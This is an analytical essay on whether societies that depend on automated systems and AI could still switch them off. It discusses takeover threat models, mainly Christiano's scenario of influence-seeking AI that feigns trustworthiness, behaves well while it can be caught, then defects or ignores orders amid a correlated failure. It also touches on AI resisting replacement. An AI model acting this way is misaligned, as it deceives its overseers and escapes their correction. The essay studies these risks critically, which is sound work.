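An AI model can also become unavailable while it is working normally. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately stop all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

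Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the matter, argued that the finding was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. It also added a new safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of about 18 days, or 19 according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026).

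Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably a better measure of how many people could use the model than of how many relied on it, because Anthropic had released it only three days earlier. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before Fable 5 returned.

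Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and so did its competitors' models. Anthropic's announcements don't include figures for what customers used instead, but many could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The suspension was therefore an easy test. If the government had withdrawn a model that hospitals and delivery companies had used for three years, the staff and software that did the work before might no longer have been there.

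The withdrawal of a model calls for different precautions from a breakdown. Engineers restored Microsoft's email in about a day, but engineers can't lift an export control. Extra computers don't help either. Anthropic also offered Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a customer who rented it from two of them as a precaution would have lost both. A useful backup has to be a different model, and to protect against a government order it may have to come from a different country.

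The model also returned with a new safeguard, which blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming work and passed them to Opus 4.8. A company that had built an automatic process around Fable 5 in June could have found in July that Opus 4.8 was doing some of the work.

AI may make such a loss easier to survive in one respect. Language models take instructions in ordinary language, so a company can often replace one with another faster than it could replace older software. It still has to check that the new model does the job well enough. A grocer with two days of stock could switch in time if it had already tested a substitute, but not if testing took three weeks.

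## Could a dependent society still switch its machines off?

A machine can cause trouble without breaking down. People may come to dislike what it does and find that they depend on it too much to stop it. The argument that a whole society could get stuck in this way, in a *dependence trap*, has five premises:

1. Organisations that hand more decisions to machines outcompete those that hand over fewer.
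2. The machines' decisions become too fast, too numerous or too complex for people to understand.
3. As people stop doing the work, the staff, skills and equipment for doing it without the machines disappear.
4. Eventually, stopping the machines would cost more than letting them continue, even if they are doing harm.
5. People don't stop something if stopping costs them more than continuing.

If all five are true, nobody stops the machines.

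Suppose a city's delivery software begins to favour expensive suppliers, which costs residents £10 million a year. If the city switched the software off, its shops would be short of food for weeks, at a cost of £500 million. Keeping the software for another twenty years would cost only £200 million, so the city leaves it on. When the city still employed a hundred dispatchers, switching the software off might have cost £5 million, and the city would have done it immediately.

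The city keeps its software because everyone would be worse off without it. In a competitive market, firms may keep their machines running even though they would all be better off if they stopped together, because the first to stop would lose its customers to the rest. A law that applied to every firm could solve that problem, but it wouldn't help the city, which needs another way to deliver food.

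### Wiener, Kaczynski and Joy

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early argument for the second premise. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) disputed the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. One of his examples was a program that learned to play checkers from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

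Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But if the machine works faster than they can follow, their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant". To prevent a disaster, people need a switch and need to know when to use it. He compared people who have only the switch to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel where their limbs are.

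He also imagined an owner who programmed his bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory owner could have stopped his machines on any day of those six months, and doing so would have saved him money. Wiener's argument shows that people may stop a machine too late, but not that they may depend on it too much to stop it. Speed wasn't really the owner's problem either, since he could have counted his bottles once a month.

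The part about dependence appears in a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a wide audience in his *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy (2000) condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought its reasoning deserved an answer.

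Kaczynski described two possible futures. In the first, people would hand one decision after another to machines because the machines' decisions brought better results. He did not expect machines to seize power. In time, the decisions that keep society running might become too complex for people to make intelligently, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the second, people would keep control of the machines, but a small elite would control the most important ones.

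A society's dependence on machines doesn't by itself mean that they control it, although Kaczynski concluded that machines people couldn't turn off would be "in effective control". If a rich country switched off its power grid for a year, a great many people would probably die, but the grid doesn't govern the country. People decide which power stations to build, regulate the prices and replace one part while the rest keeps running. Machines would be in control only if people also could neither change nor replace them.

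The second premise doesn't by itself supply what is missing. It is hard to direct something you don't understand, but people regularly do this with human experts. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still find out how many of the surgeon's other patients recovered. This works only if the results are visible and somebody reports them honestly.

### When automated systems fail together

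In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, described how judging by results could fail. He argued that machine learning would make it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they can't. For instance, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime. An AI system that aims to reduce reports might do it by discouraging complaints and hiding the force's failures.

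If every large institution worked like this, the published results would keep improving while people understood less and less of what was happening. Christiano thinks people could at first fix such problems by improving the measures, until the system became too complex for them to correct by their own reasoning. He expects that some countries might try to slow down but would soon fall behind the others economically and militarily.

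The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. People therefore couldn't tell from its scores what it was after, and if they chose the systems that seemed most trustworthy, they would favor those best at seeming trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

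As long as people can catch and replace a misbehaving system, its best strategy is to behave well. Some systems would still fail visibly, and people would fix them. But if people fixed every failure promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course.

Meanwhile, society would become more dependent on automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together, which Christiano calls a *correlated automation failure*. The influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

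Christiano expects the failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is already weak. The shock exposes a few systems to conditions unlike their training, and they start to misbehave. This disrupts conditions for other systems, which then fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes as institutions stop working. He finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without machines unless they had already made a large and probably expensive effort to reduce their dependence on machines.

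After the 2003 blackout, engineers could rebuild the grid without any resistance from it. In Christiano's scenario, the survivors would face capable AI systems that they probably couldn't get rid of. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Automated systems without hidden aims have often failed together in unusual conditions. The hidden aims in this scenario, which would make the loss permanent, are more speculative. The post gives an argument for expecting them, but no experiments or estimates. Systems with a lot of influence might try to prevent a catastrophe, since they would have a lot to lose in one. They would have a reason to cause one mainly if they expected people to take their influence away, or expected to seize much more in the confusion.

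Christiano wrote in the comments on *What failure looks like* that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it would be hard to go back if they didn't. Once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, he said, they would have no other options, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to undo the change.

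The talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives another reason why people's understanding might fade. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand the job quite well, but AI may take over deployment too.

#### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected in the same comments that a partial loss of control would be unstable. He argued that people whose AI did roughly what they wanted would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, such as that done by software that manipulates people into clicking on things. If they had already lost the power to undo it, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control of the future. He could, however, imagine AI taking over some countries while people still ran the rest. Christiano had already accepted that the period between things going wrong and an outright takeover might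 be short, perhaps about a year.

This matters for the dependence trap, an in-between state in which people regret what the machines do but keep using them. If Shulman is right, good AI would also make the trap easier to leave. It could explain what other systems were doing, write the software to replace them and help retrain staff, so the third and fourth premises might become less true as machines improved. But people would need to trust the AI helping them, and in the bad cases they would have no good way to tell whether they should.

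Shulman was discussing AI far more capable than any that existed in 2019. With ordinary software, organisations can stay in between for decades. Some banks still run programs from the 1970s, partly because replacing them is expensive and risky.

### Losing influence while the machines work

People could also lose control without any failure or hostile AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if the machines do their jobs well.

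People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because armies need soldiers, governments need taxpayers and companies need workers. A society that fails to meet people's basic needs therefore eventually collapses. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

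In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies supply goods such as coffee because people have money to buy them, and most people get that money by working. If AI did the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

This could happen while people were getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while consumer spending falls from 70% of it to 14%. Consumers can buy twice as much as before, but businesses now make 86% of their sales elsewhere, perhaps by building computers for other machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In a more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

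According to the paper, alternatives might also decay before machines can do the work, because firms and students stop investing in the skills for a job once they expect a machine to take it over. This makes the takeover more likely, since fewer skilled people are left to compete with the machine when it arrives.

AI could replace people as artists and even as companions. More of what people read, watch and believe would then come from machines, some of which might exploit human weaknesses. Citizens could also lose influence over the state. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work and so have less reason to give them a say, while AI would give it new ways to influence them.

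Companies that gain from replacing people could use their growing wealth to influence government policy and public opinion. This might stop citizens from using the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to resist losing it in others. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

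Gradual disempowerment differs from a breakdown because the machines keep delivering goods as people lose influence. When a delivery system fails, people want it back, and paper records or spare lorries help them until it returns. Under gradual disempowerment, such fallbacks could still help, but mainly by giving people bargaining power, since a threat to stop the machines is credible only if people can live without them.

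*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and offers mostly indirect evidence. Workers' share of income counts partly against the argument, because it stayed steady through a century of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete with people at almost every kind of mental work.

Governments that live on oil money provide a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and give them little political power, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. A government that needs its citizens less can still answer to them, at least if strong institutions already exist. But even the richest of these states needs human police, soldiers and engineers, so none of them shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone.

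### Would people let it happen?

People who lose their jobs or their say in politics usually object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies using their wealth to win favourable laws, but leave out the corrections that such objections can bring about. For example, if companies replace many workers, the workers may strike or elect a government that limits further replacement.

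Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

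He also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies introduce AI. The "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to overcome quite different institutions in each place.

If enough people believe a prediction of disempowerment and act on it, they may keep it from coming true. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, the point at which society's reaction to the AI it expects becomes strong enough to redirect how AI develops.

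Revolts like the Luddites' are a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt its outcome. The Luddites lost, and the machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect, that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also expects many people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it, which would make withdrawal harder.

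The Hollywood writers did better than the Luddites and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had bargaining power because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence. The two papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because resistance can work but probably works best before the machines can do the resisters' jobs.

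Jedlička's examples also count against the fifth premise. Strikers give up wages they may never recover, and people have fought wars for independence that left them poorer. People sometimes accept a large loss because they think something is unfair or want to run their own affairs. They also stop things when the danger is plain enough, as American officials did when halting departures in November 2026.

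The first premise has exceptions too. A power grid or an air traffic control service usually has no local rival that could take its customers, so it can keep people and equipment in reserve if somebody will pay for them. Competition between countries is harder to escape, because no government can pass a law that binds all the others.

### The right to stop and the ability to stop

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues in its discussion of the "off switch" that an override isn't much use without a fallback. An organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

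In practice, a society can stop a harmful system only if someone notices the harm, finds out which machines are involved and has the authority to act, and if essential services can continue in the meantime. Switching off one program may not be enough if other copies keep running or if people and other software have already acted on its output. For instance, a company could switch off its ordering software and still receive a month of deliveries from bad orders that its suppliers had already accepted.

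Sienicki and Sienicki put these factors into a formula, but they say it isn't a measuring scale and that the effect of each factor depends on the case. Their framework is therefore better for finding what an organisation has forgotten than for calculating whether it is safe. When the US government had Fable 5 withdrawn, it had the legal right to do so, and it was able to in practice because people still had other models.

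They also set a high standard for the claim that people have lost control for good. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. Permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Someone who believes in the dependence trap must therefore show that people couldn't realistically regain their influence, not just that doing so would cause great hardship.

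#### Stopping in stages

The fourth premise makes withdrawal look harder than it often is, because it considers only stopping everything at once or never stopping. The city with the biased delivery software could instead move ten of its hundred districts to a different system each year. If this costs £8 million a year, the full change would cost £80 million over ten years. The old software would still do £10 million of harm in the first year, £9 million in the second, and so on down to £1 million in the tenth, for a total of £55 million. Gradual replacement would therefore cost £135 million, compared with £200 million for doing nothing and £500 million for switching off in one day.

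Countries have shut down major technologies they relied on. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 and closed its last reactors in 2023. People still argue about whether that was wise, partly because Germany could have burned less coal if it had kept them. But other kinds of power station replaced the reactors, so the country didn't have to learn to live without electricity.

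Withdrawal can also be partial. The city might let the software keep planning routes, which it does well, and have people choose suppliers again, since the software's choice of suppliers caused the trouble. A few buyers could do this work without the city rebuilding the whole dispatch office.

But a slow withdrawal takes money and a system that keeps working properly until its replacement is ready. Each new council has to continue what the last one began, although the savings come mostly at the end. If the city waits too long, the supplier of the alternative system may have gone out of business, and leaving will cost more.

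Staged withdrawal is a good way out of the trap when the software is ordinary and won't resist being replaced. It works much less well against Christiano's influence-seeking AI, which could use the ten years to make itself harder to remove, or act before the city had finished withdrawing. If the city suspected this, it would need to cut the software off quickly, which would be safe only if the city already had another way to feed people.

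## Could such a failure become a global catastrophe?

No failure of automated coordination has yet caused a global catastrophe, meaning mass death across much of the world with little outside help available. People have predicted one for more than fifty years, and their forecasts help show what would have to happen for one to occur.

### Vacca's dark age

Vacca (1971) argued in *The Coming Dark Age* that large technological systems were outgrowing people's ability to control them. He thought a big city could survive a crisis in any one system, but saw a danger that several would fail in the same place by chance and then make one another worse.

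His example is set in the United States in January. Roads and railways jam on the same day, so the next shift of air traffic controllers can't get to work. An exhausted controller lets two airliners collide, and they fall onto a power line. Its load moves to other lines that are already full, and the grid shuts down from Illinois to Massachusetts for many days. In New York, snowploughs and fire engines can't get through streets full of abandoned cars. Millions of people die within two weeks, mostly from cold and hunger, and plague then kills half the survivors.

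Vacca expected breakdowns like this to start a dark age between 1985 and 1995. It would last perhaps a century, and 450 million people would die. He got that figure by supposing that half of the about 900 million people in the most developed countries might die, not by calculating it from the scenario. He thought poorer countries would suffer much less at first.

Chance can explain the first step of the story but not the rest. If a city's roads and railways each seize up on one day in 500, independently of each other, both will seize up on the same day about once in 685 years. Among a hundred such cities, that would happen somewhere about every seven years. But if a third independent system failed at the same rate, all three would fail on the same day in a given city only about once in 340,000 years. The forecast therefore depends on failures causing other failures, and on nobody interrupting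 the chain.

The blackout of August 2003 tested part of that chain. It reached most of the states in Vacca's scenario, including New York, but New York City had its power back after 29 hours, with about 90 extra deaths. There was little looting, unlike in the city's 1977 blackout. The weather was much milder than in Vacca's scenario, but Texas had a winter blackout in February 2021, when a storm froze power plants and gas supplies. More than four million homes lost power, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. That disaster was still thousands of times smaller than the one Vacca described.

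In notes he added in 2000, Vacca admitted that he had been wrong to expect the dark age before the end of the millennium. He called it a "grievous mistake" for a futurist to be so definite about such a short period. He still believed that one blocked system could bring down the others, and he thought the risk was taking new forms, partly because much of the complexity was now hidden in software that few people understood. But he said that nobody could sensibly forecast a date for the dark age.

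### Sweden's vulnerability committee

In 1977 Sweden's defence minister appointed a committee, Sårbarhetskommittén (SÅRK), to study how vulnerable computers had made the country. The committee found no other country that had held a public inquiry into the whole subject. It published its final report, *ADB och samhällets sårbarhet* ("Computing and the vulnerability of society"), in 1979.

The committee divided the sources of vulnerability into two groups. The external ones were crime (including terrorism), political pressure such as trade sanctions, war, and natural disasters or accidents. The internal ones came from the way organisations used computers. They included:

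- concentration of computing in a few large centres and in the big cities
- links that let a fault in one system harm others
- reliance on a few key employees, often with poor documentation of their work
- weak emergency plans
- dependence on foreign parts, repairs and data processing
- registers of people and companies that an enemy could exploit

In instructions to the committee, the minister estimated that about 80% of data processing took place in big-city areas and warned that the chances of going back to manual routines were steadily shrinking.

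The committee concluded that the vulnerability was unacceptably high and would keep rising without countermeasures. It also warned that its long list of risks could give too gloomy an impression, and accepted that a developed society couldn't do without computers.

The committee proposed a law under which public bodies other than the armed forces would need a permit for any computer use that might create such risks. The authorities would check things like backup routines (including manual ones), emergency plans and staffing, and would refuse a permit only in exceptional cases. Private companies would need permits only for certain registers of people. Important companies, such as banks, transport companies and food retailers, would have to report what systems they used and where. The data inspection authority would supervise the permits and give advice. Two of the committee's seven members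 recorded reservations.

The committee was right about concentration and links between systems, but it missed some of what came later. After interviewing large computer users, it judged that poor hardware and software were not a serious source of vulnerability, except in uses such as traffic control. Faulty software later contributed to the 2003 blackout and the Amazon and Microsoft outages. The committee also expected smaller and cheaper computers to make computing easier to spread around. They did, but companies later moved much of their work into a few huge cloud centres because that was cheaper and more convenient.

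American computer scientists were less worried. Ware (1981) responded to the Swedes' questions in *Security, Privacy, and National Vulnerability*, a paper published by the research organisation RAND. He thought the idea that "a computer is different" was often a myth that hid the real issues, and that dangers such as an attack on a computing centre had technical or other solutions. *Resiliency of the computerized society* (1983), a paper for an American computer conference, concluded that modern societies, or at least the United States, still appeared able to absorb large computer failures without grave and lasting harm.

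The Swedish and American conclusions are compatible, because a country can have unacceptably vulnerable computers and still recover when they fail. The American conclusion has held up well so far, because the large failures of the next four decades caused no lasting collapse. But the 1983 paper was about a society in which many offices still had paper files and staff who knew how to use them.

### Was the year 2000 problem a false alarm?

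Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A pension program might calculate that someone born in 1930 was minus 30 years old. Computers all over the world had the same flaw, and it would take effect in all of them at almost the same time. This made it a good example of a possible common-cause failure. Some people predicted long blackouts and food shortages.

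Organisations spent heavily on repairing the Y2K bug, with the US Commerce Department putting the American bill at about $100 billion. When 2000 arrived, there were many small failures but no disaster, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented one.

Sceptics point to countries such as Italy, which spent much less on repairs and started later but had few serious problems. If the danger had been as great as the worst forecasts suggested, those countries should have suffered badly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they often used imported software that suppliers had already fixed, some relied less on computers, and they could learn from the repairs others had made.

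Programmers found and fixed many real date faults before 2000, and some of those they missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months before anyone noticed, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The repairs probably prevented many wrong bills, failed payments and stopped machines. But for society to collapse, as some predicted, these faults would also have had to set off others faster than people could fix them, and that didn't happen even where preparation was poor. The episode is therefore evidence against the idea that widespread small faults will easily grow into a catastrophe.

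The year 2000 changeover is much weaker evidence about how a surprise failure would go. Companies knew the date years in advance, so they could test their systems, cancel holidays and have engineers waiting at midnight. The flight plan with two points called DVL reached the British software without warning.

### What a global catastrophe would require

A failure of automated coordination would have to meet four conditions at once to kill people on a global scale:

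1. Several essential systems fail together, so that one can't stand in for another.
2. The failures span many regions, so little help can come from outside.
3. They last for weeks or more, which is longer than most stocks and emergency supplies.
4. They cut off power, water or food.

None of the known failures met all four conditions. The Amazon and Microsoft outages affected users in many countries, but power, water and food supplies kept going. The 2003 blackout cut off power and stopped some water pumps, but only in part of North America. The flash crash and the two air traffic failures didn't stop any of these supplies.

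Every known failure of automation lacked the third condition. Bad software usually leaves the equipment undamaged, so engineers can restart the service once they understand the fault. To last for weeks, a failure would probably have to destroy equipment, keep coming back after each repair, or cut off the power, phones and transport that repair crews need.

Software can destroy equipment. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by sending commands that disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it at the wrong moments. Large transformers would be even harder to replace, because they are often custom-built and take one to two years to make. But it would be difficult to destroy many of them at once, because protective relays can disconnect them, as they did in the 2003 blackout. An accident would have to defeat this protection in many places, which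 an attacker could do deliberately. A global catastrophe is therefore more plausible from a deliberate attack on software than from an ordinary bug.

### Farming without industry

A few researchers have tried to estimate how much food the world could grow if electricity and industry stopped almost everywhere. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) considered four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a severe solar storm, coordinated cyber-attacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work. They didn't estimate how likely any of these was, and they didn't consider an accidental software failure.

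They divided the world's farmland into a grid of cells up to about nine kilometres across. For each cell, they collected figures on yields, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted a statistical model of the form

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ,

where the x's are the conditions in a cell and the β's measure how much each one matters. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing one input cuts the yield by 40% and losing another cuts it by 20%, the farm keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of its harvest.

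To predict the harvest after a catastrophe, they replaced today's inputs with what farmers might still have. In the first year, farmers could run their machines on stored diesel. They would have leftover nitrogen fertiliser equal to about 12% of normal use and a similar share of their usual pesticides, but they could not use irrigation that needed powered pumps. After that, they would have no machines, artificial fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle would pull the ploughs, and their manure would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

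| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses would be worst where farming is most industrial. In later years yields would fall by almost 48% in North America and by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe, but by only about 26% in Africa. This fits Vacca's expectation that poorer countries would lose less at first. However, African harvests are already smaller, and many African countries import food.

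These estimates are very uncertain. The model compares places that use fewer inputs today with places that use more, but those places also differ in other ways. For rice, it implied that yields would rise by over 10% without pesticides, which probably isn't a real effect. It was also poor at predicting low yields, which matter most in this scenario. Moersdorf and colleagues had no global data on improved crop varieties and think that leaving them out probably made the losses look too small. The first author's earlier thesis, *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf, 2021), gave losses of 10–30% in the first year and 34–43% later. It used the same approach, so the similar results aren't independent confirmation.

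If yields fell by 45%, there might still be almost enough food for everyone if people ate nearly all of the remaining crops themselves. People now eat only a little over half of the world's crop calories directly, and most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. Making this change would require slaughtering most of the livestock, rationing the grain and carrying it from places with too much to places with too little. Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that some transport would keep working, so farmers could still get supplies and food could still reach people. Under the fragility claim, this coordination might fail, so the death toll could depend more on coordination than on the harvest.

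*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the later-year yields to estimate that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports of the same four crops. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, when smoke would block sunlight, most countries would lose 50–100%, mainly because the biggest exporters would suffer so much.

In the model, a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20. If its harvest falls by 30%, it still exports 14 tonnes in the model and keeps 56. A real government would be much more likely to ban exports, since even the whole harvest of 70 tonnes is less than the 80 its people usually eat. The model also leaves out damage to ports, ships and payments. Countries that rely on imports could therefore lose much more than estimated.

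Jehn and colleagues also put the chance of at least one major shock to food production this century at over 90%. Most of that figure comes from the chance that several major farming regions have bad harvests at the same time, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of losing infrastructure. The studies suggest that losing industry everywhere for more than a year could be a global catastrophe, but they don't suggest that machine failures are likely to cause such a loss.

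### Harm that builds up slowly

The scenarios so far start with one enormous failure. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also destroy humanity or permanently cripple civilisation through many smaller failures. Kasirzadeh contrasts *decisive* risk, in which a very capable AI system causes a sudden disaster, with *accumulative* risk, in which a series of smaller, connected disruptions gradually weakens society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

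In the city with automated deliveries, for example, cuts might remove the spare lorries one year and the last dispatchers who could plan by hand the next. A wave of convincing fake messages might then leave people unsure which emergency announcements to believe. None of these problems would be a catastrophe by itself, but after all three, a flood that the city could once have handled might become one.

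Suppose, for example, that the city can withstand any shock smaller than 100 on some invented scale, and that a larger one comes once in 200 years. Suppose also that shocks larger than 60 come once in 20 years. If small harms reduce the city's strength from 100 to 60, a collapse becomes ten times as likely, even though the floods and storms are no worse than before.

Small harms can add up to a catastrophe only if they outpace repairs. If a city loses three points of strength a year and regains two, it would fall from 100 to 60 in forty years. If it regains all three, its strength would not decline, however many small failures it has. The argument depends on whether people repair the damage and learn from it, and the evidence is mixed. After the 2003 blackout, the United States made its reliability rules for the grid compulsory. But the head of the FAA said that the safeguards his agency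 added after a router failure in 2009 hadn't been effective.

Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile people who worry about AI's present harms with people who worry about extinction, because those harms could lead to extinction. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to criticise a model by three other philosophers of how humanity might survive AI. She argues that the model would need to be more complicated to cover the ways a threat could develop.

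The weakness of the accumulative view is that quiet years seem to fit it as well as bad ones, since the damage is supposed to build up out of sight. It does make one testable prediction, which is that a society losing resilience should take longer to recover from shocks of the same size. Six well-documented failures in different industries are far too few to show such a trend, but a power company or air traffic service could look for one in its own records.

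### How much do the failed forecasts matter?

Vacca's forecast was wrong, and so were the worst predictions for the year 2000. This is good evidence against the view that a catastrophe is almost certain to come soon. If the chance had been 10% a year since 1971, the world would have had only a 0.3% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 1% a year, it would have had about a 58% chance. Half a century without a catastrophe therefore rules out only the higher rates, as with accidental nuclear detonations.

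The record is an even weaker guide to today's risk if the risk has grown along with dependence on machines. Suppose the risk was 0.1% a year in 1971 and doubled every ten years. By 2026 it would be about 4.5% a year, but there would still have been about a 54% chance of no catastrophe before then. The early years would have been safe mostly because people could manage without the machines.

There is no evidence that the risk doubled every ten years. It may have fallen, because engineers have had fifty years to learn from smaller failures and add protection. Growing dependence increases the harm a long outage would do, but it doesn't by itself make one more likely. Anyone who dismisses the past safety record because dependence has grown needs to show that protection and repair haven't kept up.

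Nobody has ever seen a failure of automated coordination kill even a million people, so the argument that one could become a global catastrophe has to rely much more on theory than warnings about pandemics did. Some warnings do come true after several false alarms. American officials feared a deadly flu pandemic in 1976 that never came, and the 2009 pandemic was milder than many people expected, but Covid-19 then killed millions. Scientists already knew that pandemics could do this, though, because one had killed tens of millions of people in 1918.

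The failed forecasts underestimated people's ability to repair what broke. Vacca expected each failure to cause the next while people could do little to stop it, and the most pessimistic year 2000 predictions made a similar assumption. In the failures since then, people have usually restored services within days. To avoid the same mistake, a new warning should explain why repair would fail, for instance because an attacker had destroyed equipment that takes a year to replace.

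## What keeps a society able to run without its machines?

Engineers have usually repaired failed systems within a day or so, but people still need food, money and medical care in the meantime. Some precautions make systems less likely to fail together, and others help people manage until the repair is finished. All of them cost money even when nothing breaks.

### Different suppliers and designs

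If a city's two supermarket chains use different planning software on different cloud services, one fault is less likely to stop both. This kind of variety weakens the second step in the argument that such a society is fragile, which is that machines can fail widely and together.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains that the new content needed a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Macs kept working, as did Windows computers with other security software, so an organisation with a mixture could keep using some of its computers.

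A second supplier only helps if it can take the extra load. If two suppliers share the work equally, each must keep half its capacity idle to replace the other. With four, each needs to keep only a quarter idle. The customer also pays more fees and has to train staff on several systems.

Different designs can still share flaws. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some variety in design is still worth paying for when a shared failure would be deadly. The Airbus A320 has two kinds of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and software.

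Companies can also stagger changes. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of computers first, it would have seen the crashes and could have spared the rest. But a gradual release only catches faults that show up quickly, and Microsoft's defect in 2026 stayed hidden for months.

### Slack between systems

Slack is spare stock, time or capacity that absorbs a failure before it reaches the next system. It also gives people more time to take over when machines fail.

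Suppose a city's planning software has a serious outage once every five years. Half of these outages last more than one day, a quarter more than two, and so on. Shops with two days of food run short once in 20 years, and shops with four days once in 80 years. Each extra day of stock costs about the same but prevents only half as many shortages as the day before it, so the first few days are the best value. If an attack destroyed equipment that takes months to replace, four days of food would help much less.

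Governments sometimes require reserves that companies wouldn't pay for. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They have released some of it in several crises, including after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Oil is easier to stockpile than fresh milk, which spoils in less than 90 days, or electricity, which is expensive to store.

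### Automatic pauses

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically stops an activity once it passes a set limit. It can interrupt a cascade that is too fast for people to handle and give them time to work out what is happening.

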